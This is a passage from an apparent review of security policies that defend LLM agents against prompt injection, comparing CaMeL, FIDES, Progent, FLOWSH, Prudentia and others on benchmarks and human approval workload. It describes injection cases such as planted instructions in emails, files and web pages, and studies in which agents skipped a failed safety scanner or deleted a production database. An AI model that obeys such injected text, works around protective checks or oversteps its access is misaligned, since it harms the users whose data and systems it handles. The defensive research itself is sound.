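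The action selector is the most restrictive. A customer-service chatbot of this kind might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. The model never receives the order records, so nothing an attacker has written in them can affect it. For the same reason, the chatbot cannot read the order and explain why it is late.

Context minimisation defends against malicious instructions from users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers, and the software then deletes the customer's message from the model's context, so the model doesn't see the discount instructions when it writes its reply.

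One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an assistant that finds and organises files on a user's computer. A user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into a folder called "Taxes", or to identify songs through an online service and rename the files by artist and title. The attacker controls the contents or names of some files. The action selector, plan-then-execute, map-reduce and Dual LLM patterns suit this assistant.

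The tax request fits map-reduce well. As in the invoice example, a separate model can give a yes or no for each PDF, and ordinary code can move the files that get a yes. Renaming songs is riskier because each new name is free text from outside. If a title contains an injection, so will the file name, which another agent may later read.

This approach shows a developer clearly what each agent can do wrong, and the list of possible actions already sets many of the limits a policy would. It suits a company that needs one assistant for invoices and another for customer questions, but not users who want a single assistant for whatever comes up, which the paper does not claim to support.

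### Two general rules or many specific ones?

Costa and colleagues come closest to arguing that a few general rules are enough once the data has labels. They say the properties that their label tracking can enforce are enough to stop most practical prompt injections, and they built all their AgentDojo policies from the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules.

Conseca, CSAgent and ROPE argue the opposite, that the right rule depends on the user's request. ROPE's tests support this, since the agent completed more tasks when a model chose the rules for each task than under one set of default rules.

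The difference is smaller than it looks, because Costa and colleagues' general rules also need decisions about each application. They assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools:

- For 21 tools, including those for payments, bookings and deleting email, the decision to call the tool must be trusted.
- For the 5 tools that send messages, create events or add text to files, either a trusted decision or a permitted flow of data is enough.
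- For the tool that adds participants to a calendar event, both conditions must hold.

Costa and colleagues also added a ban on untrusted links to the permitted-flow rule, because a web address can carry private data to an attacker's server. They note that the right policy for a tool may vary with the application and the user's request. General rules save the work of writing conditions for every task, but somebody who knows the application and what each tool does still has to label the data and choose a rule for each tool.

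### AgentDyn: tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes policies look more useful than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan while it works. Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20 data-dependent tasks, so the two papers probably use different criteria. By either count, an agent that plans everything at the start could still do most of the tasks.

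AgentDyn has 560 attack cases and 60 tasks, which cover shopping, software development on GitHub and daily life. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. An agent that ignores every instruction in fetched text fails these tasks.

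Li and colleagues tested three of the systems described above. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate:

| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 36.7% / 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% / 11.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 13.3% / 0.0% | 33.3% / 3.1% |
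| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% / 11.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 0.5% | 11.7% / 5.9% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. Its perfect security score is therefore little evidence of security, since an agent that never finishes a task gives an attacker few opportunities. Progent can update its rules, but the model that writes them struggled to choose the right permissions from more than 30 tools, and the model's mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT preserved more of the agent's usefulness by checking departures from the plan as they arose, though it still depended heavily on the initial plan.

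Without a policy, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks and followed 9.0% of the injections. Li and colleagues conclude that such training may be the more practical defence. That conclusion is reasonable if a 9% failure rate against standard attacks is tolerable, but Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks adapted to a trained model can succeed far more often.

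These models date from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues chose them because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack, and they report that the defences also did badly with models such as GPT-5.1. They told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, so the user could not step in when a task was blocked.

AgentDyn does not settle the argument about general and specific rules. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES, though its trusted-action policy would probably block many of these tasks, because the agent has to act on what it reads. Progent and DRIFT write rules for each task, and they also blocked a great deal. All three systems decide most of what the agent may do before it has seen the data. ROPE applies its rules once the data is available, checking where each value came from. In its designers' tests on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the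 share of tasks completed by only 10 percentage points.

AgentDyn also shows that a single label for a whole web page can be too coarse. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a person's own website, whereas AgentDyn puts it where an outsider could really place it, such as in an advertising banner or a review. One page can therefore contain both a genuine request from the shop to log in and an attacker's instruction to send money. To treat them differently, the agent's software would have to label each part of the page by its author.

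### Shells, browsers and screens

A rule about `send_email` can check the recipient because the tool has a field for it. A command shell has one field, the command, and a short command can do almost anything. For example, `curl URL | bash` downloads a program and runs it, so its effects depend on a file that nobody has read yet.

Kim and colleagues, who developed FLOWSH, describe a user who asks an agent to find research related to a confidential project and compare it with the project. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison tool called `acme-compare`. Installing the tool puts the attacker's code in a protected folder, and running it sends the confidential design document to the attacker's server. Neither command looks suspicious. A fixed list of permitted websites does not solve the problem, because fetching a public page is harmless unless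 the address contains a secret.

FLOWSH therefore evaluates a command by its effects. It can discard file changes after the command has finished, but it has to check network requests before they leave, because it cannot take back data that a server has received. Even a request to read a page counts as sending data, since the server receives the page's address.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use a command line. They ran each task three times. In the attack cases, they assumed that an attacker completely controlled the model as soon as it read the injection. These are the results with nobody available to approve blocked actions:

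| Defence | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100.0% |
| Standard sandbox with fixed lists | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Labels on the conversation only | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0.0% |

FLOWSH completed more tasks than the other two defences that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox was more useful but let one attack through in all three runs, in which the agent overwrote a Visual Studio Code tasks file that can run code later.

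FLOWSH completed all 24 runs of the office and research tasks in which the data was either all trusted or all public, but only 6 of the 27 runs in which a task combined untrusted data with confidential data. With an ideal approver, it completed 21 of those 27. After an agent has read both kinds of data, a request to an outside server might be part of the task or an attempt to steal data, and the labels cannot distinguish the two. Terminal-Bench avoids this combination because its files start out trusted and public, which helps explain FLOWSH's better result there.

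Some of FLOWSH's limits come from its design. It stops every process when a command ends, so an agent cannot leave a web server running in the background. This limit caused 21 of the failed Terminal-Bench runs in the tests with an approver. FLOWSH also gives everything from one website the same label, although a site such as GitHub hosts text by millions of people. Kim and colleagues suggest that trusted websites could supply more precise labels themselves.

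Browsers make both problems worse. A page often mixes text by several authors, and almost everything a browser agent does is a network request, which can't be held back until the end as a file change can. An agent that controls a whole screen gives a policy even less to check, because a click carries only coordinates. If the engine relies on a model to identify what is at that position, an attacker can try to fool the model with a misleading image. FLOWSH shows that a policy can cover a very general tool if the operating system reports the tool's effects precisely, but the effects of actions on a web page happen on somebody else's server.

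### When a protective step fails

An agent can also abandon a safeguard without reading any injected text. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a step meant to protect the user fails. In one example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, confirm that it has authorisation and then upload the report. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may work around the failure by uploading the report unscanned.

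An attacker can cause this failure on purpose. If the scanner limits how many requests a company can make, an attacker who controls another program at the company can use up the allowance. The attacker never has to send the agent any text, so there is no injection for a detector to find.

Ma and colleagues ran 756 trials with seven models on tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. When they made the protective step fail, the agent dropped the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally, compared with 9 of 247 when they made a random step fail. The agent still completed the user's task in 39 of these 50 cases, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed that the protection was missing. In another experiment, agents planned to continue without protection in 68 runs even after receiving genuine evidence that a check had failed.

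A policy can prevent this if its rules apply to the harmful effect rather than the usual sequence of steps. The rule should block every upload of the report, through any tool, until there is proof that a scanner has passed the current version. If the agent edits the report after the scan, the proof no longer counts. Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS that works this way and rechecks the conditions just before each sensitive action. In a separate experiment, agents broke the protection rules 97 times in 288 runs without enforcement and never in 576 runs with it. Some models also completed more tasks when they were helped to find a safe alternative than when they were simply blocked.

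The study covered failed services rather than refusals by a policy engine, but an agent can react to either by trying another tool. A rule that covers only the usual tool is therefore likely to fail when the agent switches to a different one.

### Harm without a forbidden action

Rules about actions do not cover attacks that aim to change what the user reads. A poisoned document can make the agent write a misleading summary or tell the user to do something harmful. Narisetty and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents, and note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks.

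Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent AgentDojo's injections that make the agent recommend a place to visit, but FIDES labels the recommendation as untrusted, so the software could hide it or display a warning beside it. Hiding all untrusted text would make the agent much less useful, since people often ask an agent to report what emails and websites contain. A warning leaves the user to decide whether to believe the recommendation, and most answers will carry a warning if most draw on outside text.

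An attacker can also use actions that the policy permits. Costa and colleagues' policies allow an agent that has read untrusted text to create calendar events without participants, and to post to a Slack channel if every member may read the information and the message has no links. An outsider could get the agent to post a false announcement in the user's name. A developer could forbid both actions, but then the agent could not add a concert from a newsletter to the calendar or share a news story with colleagues.

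Limits on the number of messages or the size of a payment can reduce the damage from an attack, but they don't remove its cause. If an agent books a hotel because its reviews are good, the owner can get the booking by writing false reviews that contain no hidden instructions. The user asked for a booking based on reviews, and the agent may follow every rule about the tool, its arguments and the decision to call it.

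## How much human work do policies bring back?

Security policies bring back some of the work that an agent saves its user. People have to label data, write rules, keep both up to date and decide what to do when the policy engine blocks a call that may be legitimate. CaMeL's designers admit, in a passage Willison quotes, that their system "suffers from users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them".

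Willison doubts that ordinary users can write security policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and still hasn't fully figured out IAM, the permission system for Amazon's cloud. He hopes that good default policies and a clear interface will spare most people the work.

### Who does the work

Several people may share the work. For the Project X assistant, it could be divided like this:

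| Work | Who can do it | Project X example | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | Developer or administrator | Mark mail from outside the company as untrusted | When the agent gets a new data source |
| Writing rules | Developer, administrator or a language model | Allow `send_email` only to the manager | With each new tool, or with each task |
| Updating rules | Whoever wrote them | Cover a new `cc` field, or replace a manager who has left | When tools or staff change |
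| Answering requests | User | Decide whether the agent may write to someone else | Whenever the policy requires approval |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions, 14 let them write rules, and 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders. None asked users to label data, which Wang and colleagues attribute to labels not matching the way people think about information. But users don't have to do the labelling themselves. Mail servers already mark outside messages, and in Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES, developers label the data.

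Many of the rules in these products are plain-English files that the agent's own model reads and is supposed to follow. They are easy to write, but an injection can make the model ignore them. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence of whether users could write rules that a policy engine can enforce.

The work of maintaining policies is easy to underestimate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Users also widen an agent's access when they click "always allow" to avoid further requests, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way of narrowing it again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which they trace to a configuration that gave the agent access to live systems during development work.

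In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 did better, with exceptions. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, for example, had no setting for revoking access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

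### How long does it take to write the rules?

Nobody appears to have published how many hours it takes to label an organisation's data and to write and maintain rules for its agents. The evidence covers either older systems or small parts of this work.

According to *Tether* (2026), the security community needed around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an extension of the Linux operating system that limits what each program may do. An agent with ten tools should need far fewer rules than an operating system, so the comparison shows that writing policies can be difficult but doesn't predict how long it will take for an agent. *Tether* describes a similar process on a smaller scale. A language model proposed a policy, the researchers tested it on recorded agent sessions and checked its safety properties in Lean, and they repeated these steps until the policy stopped blocking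 legitimate work.

In *ActPlane* (2026), language models took 34 minutes to translate 607 policies into rules that an operating system can enforce, at $0.028 each. The paper estimates that writing a rule by hand costs roughly $11 at typical pay rates for American software engineers. Neither figure includes the work of deciding what the policy should be. Two-thirds of the resulting clauses only notify somebody about an action, which creates more work for whoever reads the notification.

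The one controlled study of users setting their own rules is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the cases that a language model referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

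| | Approve everything | Model refers some actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Setting rules reduced the number of requests, but the time saved, about 13 seconds, was not statistically reliable. Users might save more time in a longer trial, since they set their rules only once.

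The protection was worse because people put off most decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People who reviewed every action individually let through only 40% of the same actions. Yan cannot explain the difference, because people with rules saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules covered.

Broad categories made the choice harder. A ban on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user wanted. Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on past decisions, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times. An application-specific policy can make this kind of distinction from the start, but somebody has to know enough to write it.

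### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests for permission. The best data comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

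To test directly whether users pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 people who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less at stake than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic alternative to approval requests. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and the near-perfect attention that many security designs assume is too wide to dismiss for these reasons.

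Users also switch off permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules permit any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission requests disabled.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80. In 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

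*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a cautious engine can make an agent less safe by asking for human approval too often, because each unnecessary request uses up some of the attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve the same action repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that turned those approvals into a permanent rule, as Yan suggests, would need to confirm the rule with the user first.

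### Why an approval request is a point of attack

If the engine sends doubtful calls to a person, an attacker can try to fool that person instead. Narisetty and colleagues make this objection to RTBAS and CaMeL, which both rely on the user when untrusted data has to lead to a consequential action.

Suppose the outsider in the Project X case registers an address at `firm-example.com`, one character away from the company's real domain. The injected email contains an instruction to send a copy of the summary to the "project archive" at that address. The engine stops the call and requests approval from the user, who sees a familiar project name, a plausible reason and an address that looks right. If the user clicks "approve", the attack succeeds even though the engine worked as designed.

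In Kolluri and colleagues' system, the engine decides when to ask the user by checking labels, so an injection cannot suppress the request, but it may still influence what the user reads. They suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which the attacker cannot alter, but leave the design of such requests to future work. In the example, telling the user that the address came from an email sent by an outsider would help more than any explanation written by the agent's model.

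Even an accurate request can mislead if it covers only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. An agent might ask for permission to copy a confidential file into a shared folder, and an hour later ask to add a supplier to that folder. Each request looks reasonable, but approving both gives the supplier the file. The paper recommends that a request describe the combined consequence as well as the exact action.

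### Can a policy reduce the number of requests?

Kolluri and colleagues reply that agents already requested approval before they had policies. GitHub Copilot, for example, could read data freely in Microsoft's code editor but needed the user's permission for other tool calls. A policy engine can require less human work than an agent that requests approval before every consequential action, because the engine requests it only for actions it cannot show to be safe.

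Some of the apparent loss of usefulness in the earlier tests comes from how researchers compared the agents. They usually made the defended agent obey its policy without human help, while the undefended agent's actions all went ahead, as if a person had approved each one.

The argument that Kolluri and colleagues published in February 2026 depends on what policies are compared with, and in some products the alternative has since changed. In August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. A language model now reviews each action in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. A policy for such a product should be compared with a model that reviews actions, and its advantage is its guarantee more than the number of requests it avoids. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks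 that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had written to defeat it.

### Measuring the human work

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. For each task, let v be the number of tool calls that need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the total of v over all the tasks that the agent completes. The task completion rate with at most k interventions, written TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k approvals:

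```
load  = sum of v over completed tasks
TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)
```

TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ what it can do with unlimited help.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same three tasks. The first asks before every consequential action, while the second asks only when its policy requires it:

| Task | Result | Requests, agent that always asks | Requests, agent with a policy |
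|---|---|---|---|
| Send the Project X summary to the manager | Completed | 1 | 0 |
| Pay a bill and email the user a receipt | Completed | 2 | 1 |
| Carry out a to-do list | Failed | 5 | 4 |

The first agent's load is 1 + 2 = 3, and the second's is 0 + 1 = 1. The failed task doesn't count towards either total. The first agent completes nothing without help, so its TCR@0 is 0, its TCR@1 is 1/3 and its TCR@2 is 2/3. The second agent's TCR@0 is 1/3 and its TCR@1 is 2/3. Further approvals don't help either agent, because the third task fails anyway.

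Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the load because a user would probably notice that the agent was getting nowhere and stop it. An agent can therefore lower its load by failing more often, so the load has to be read together with the completion rate. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8 and completed 56.3% of the tasks, while the agent that always asks had a load of 59.4 and completed 72.2%.

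### Prudentia: an agent that plans around its policy

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES, whose planner sometimes opens untrusted variables unnecessarily because it isn't given the policy. Prudentia gives its planner the policies, as part of the tool descriptions, and the labels on its data, so the planner can search for a way to complete the task with little or no human approval.

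They tested four agents on AgentDojo without an attacker and counted the calls that would have needed approval. These are the results for an older reasoning model, o3-mini, and the newer GPT-5:

| Agent | o3-mini: load | o3-mini: completed alone | o3-mini: completed with unlimited help | GPT-5: load | GPT-5: completed alone | GPT-5: completed with unlimited help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
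| Labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With o3-mini, adding labels and checks to the ordinary agent loop removed a third of the approval requests without affecting the completion rate. FIDES removed more. Prudentia made only slightly fewer requests than FIDES, but it completed noticeably more tasks without human help. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asks, while FIDES needed about as many as the simple labelled agent.

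Planning around a policy seems to require a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia had a higher load than FIDES (23.8 versus 7.8) and completed fewer tasks alone (42.5% versus 50.3%). It also uses more computing, costing about 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with roughly 1 cent or less for the simple labelled agent. That is still cheap if it saves someone from reading even one request.

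Michael and Roesner describe Prudentia as demanding for users because it relies on them to override its default policies. This fits poorly with the GPT-5 results, in which most of the completed tasks involved no requests to the user. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, and even the agent that always asks needed less than one approval per completed task with either model. Wang and colleagues say that a single coding task can produce dozens, and the results do not show how many of those Prudentia would save.

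### One endorsement or ten approvals

Besides approvals, which each permit one tool call, Prudentia can request endorsements. An endorsement changes the label on a piece of data from untrusted to trusted, so the planner can read the data without restricting its later actions.

In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a harmless but untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user has to approve all ten calls unless an endorsement lets the agent carry out the whole list after a single request.

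Endorsing the whole email is quicker than approving ten calls separately, but a mistake does more damage. A user who overlooks an eleventh instruction hidden at the bottom of the email has endorsed that too, and won't be asked to approve it. The engine would then let the agent send confidential data to an outsider, because Kolluri and colleagues' rules for tools that send data allow a call if either the decision is trusted or the recipient is permitted. With separate approvals, the malicious call would appear as an eleventh request, though by then the user may be approving without reading.

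Endorsement is therefore best suited to short documents that the user can read in full. Claude Code's users seem to read plans more carefully than a series of commands, and people may take similar care with documents they are asked to endorse, but nobody has tested this.

Sometimes neither question is necessary. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and the link to reset a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and an email without an endorsement, since it only had to report what they contained, and finished with no requests. The search had found two emails about the password, one from the service's support address and one from an AOL address. Prudentia chose the first, but a user who cares about security would still have to check the link before clicking it, and the load does not include that work.

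### Browser tests

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents that uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the attacker hides instructions for one of 21 goals in a forum post or a GitLab issue. There are 48 cases on GitLab and 36 on Reddit.

The researchers marked all text from site users as untrusted and replaced it with variables, but left buttons and text boxes visible. They also required a trusted decision for seven of the agent's 12 browser tools, including clicking and typing, but not for the other five, such as scrolling.

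| Result across four models | Agent that always asks | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked or diverted, GitLab | 14.6% to 29.2% | 0% |
| Agent hijacked or diverted, Reddit | 36.1% to 61.1% | 0% |
| Average load, GitLab | 2.87 to 3.65 | 0 |
| Average load, Reddit | 1.00 to 1.67 | 0 |

Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the other agent in every test. The largest difference was on Reddit with o3-mini, where Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks and the other agent completed 25.0%, because injected text often distracted it.

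These tasks are close to ideal for Prudentia. The agent can upvote a post without knowing what it says, so it can leave all the untrusted text hidden. Replying to the most helpful comment would be much harder. The researchers also knew which parts of the two sites contained text written by users, which somebody would have to work out for every other site.

### Progent's approval settings

Progent asks for approval at another point, when a model wants to give the agent more permissions than its current policy allows. Shi and colleagues compared four ways of handling these requests on AgentDojo:

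| Setting | First policy | Requests for more permissions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates off | Accepted automatically | None, because the policy never changes | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Accepted automatically | All refused | Below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Accepted automatically | All granted | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | Reviewed by a person | Reviewed by a person | 0% |

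Users can also set different rules for different tools, such as granting new permissions automatically when a tool only reads trusted local data.

Only 6% of policy updates were requests for more permissions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that approving them takes little work. That is true of the updates, but the manual setting also requires somebody to review the first policy for every task. If an agent performed 100 tasks with three updates each, a reviewer would face about 18 such requests and 100 new policies. Reading a policy also takes more skill than approving an email to a named person. An organisation could avoid most of this work by accepting first policies automatically, but the zero in the table would then no longer apply.

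### What the counts leave out

Kolluri and colleagues count each request to a person as one intervention and assume that the person judges correctly, granting the legitimate requests and stopping the attacks. Shi and colleagues assume a similarly careful reviewer in their manual setting, while automatic approval represents someone who grants everything.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but a policy that cuts them from 50 to 5 may still leave the user as the weakest part of the system unless the remaining requests are also easier to judge.

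The measured load also excludes the work of creating labels and rules. Kolluri and colleagues took their AgentDojo policies from the FIDES tests, and for WASP they prepared the labels and sorted the tools themselves. None of that work appears in their figures. A company whose staff use the same invoice assistant thousands of times can spread the setup work over all those tasks. Someone who wants a personal assistant for a different errand each day has far fewer tasks to spread it over, and is also less likely to have an administrator to do it.
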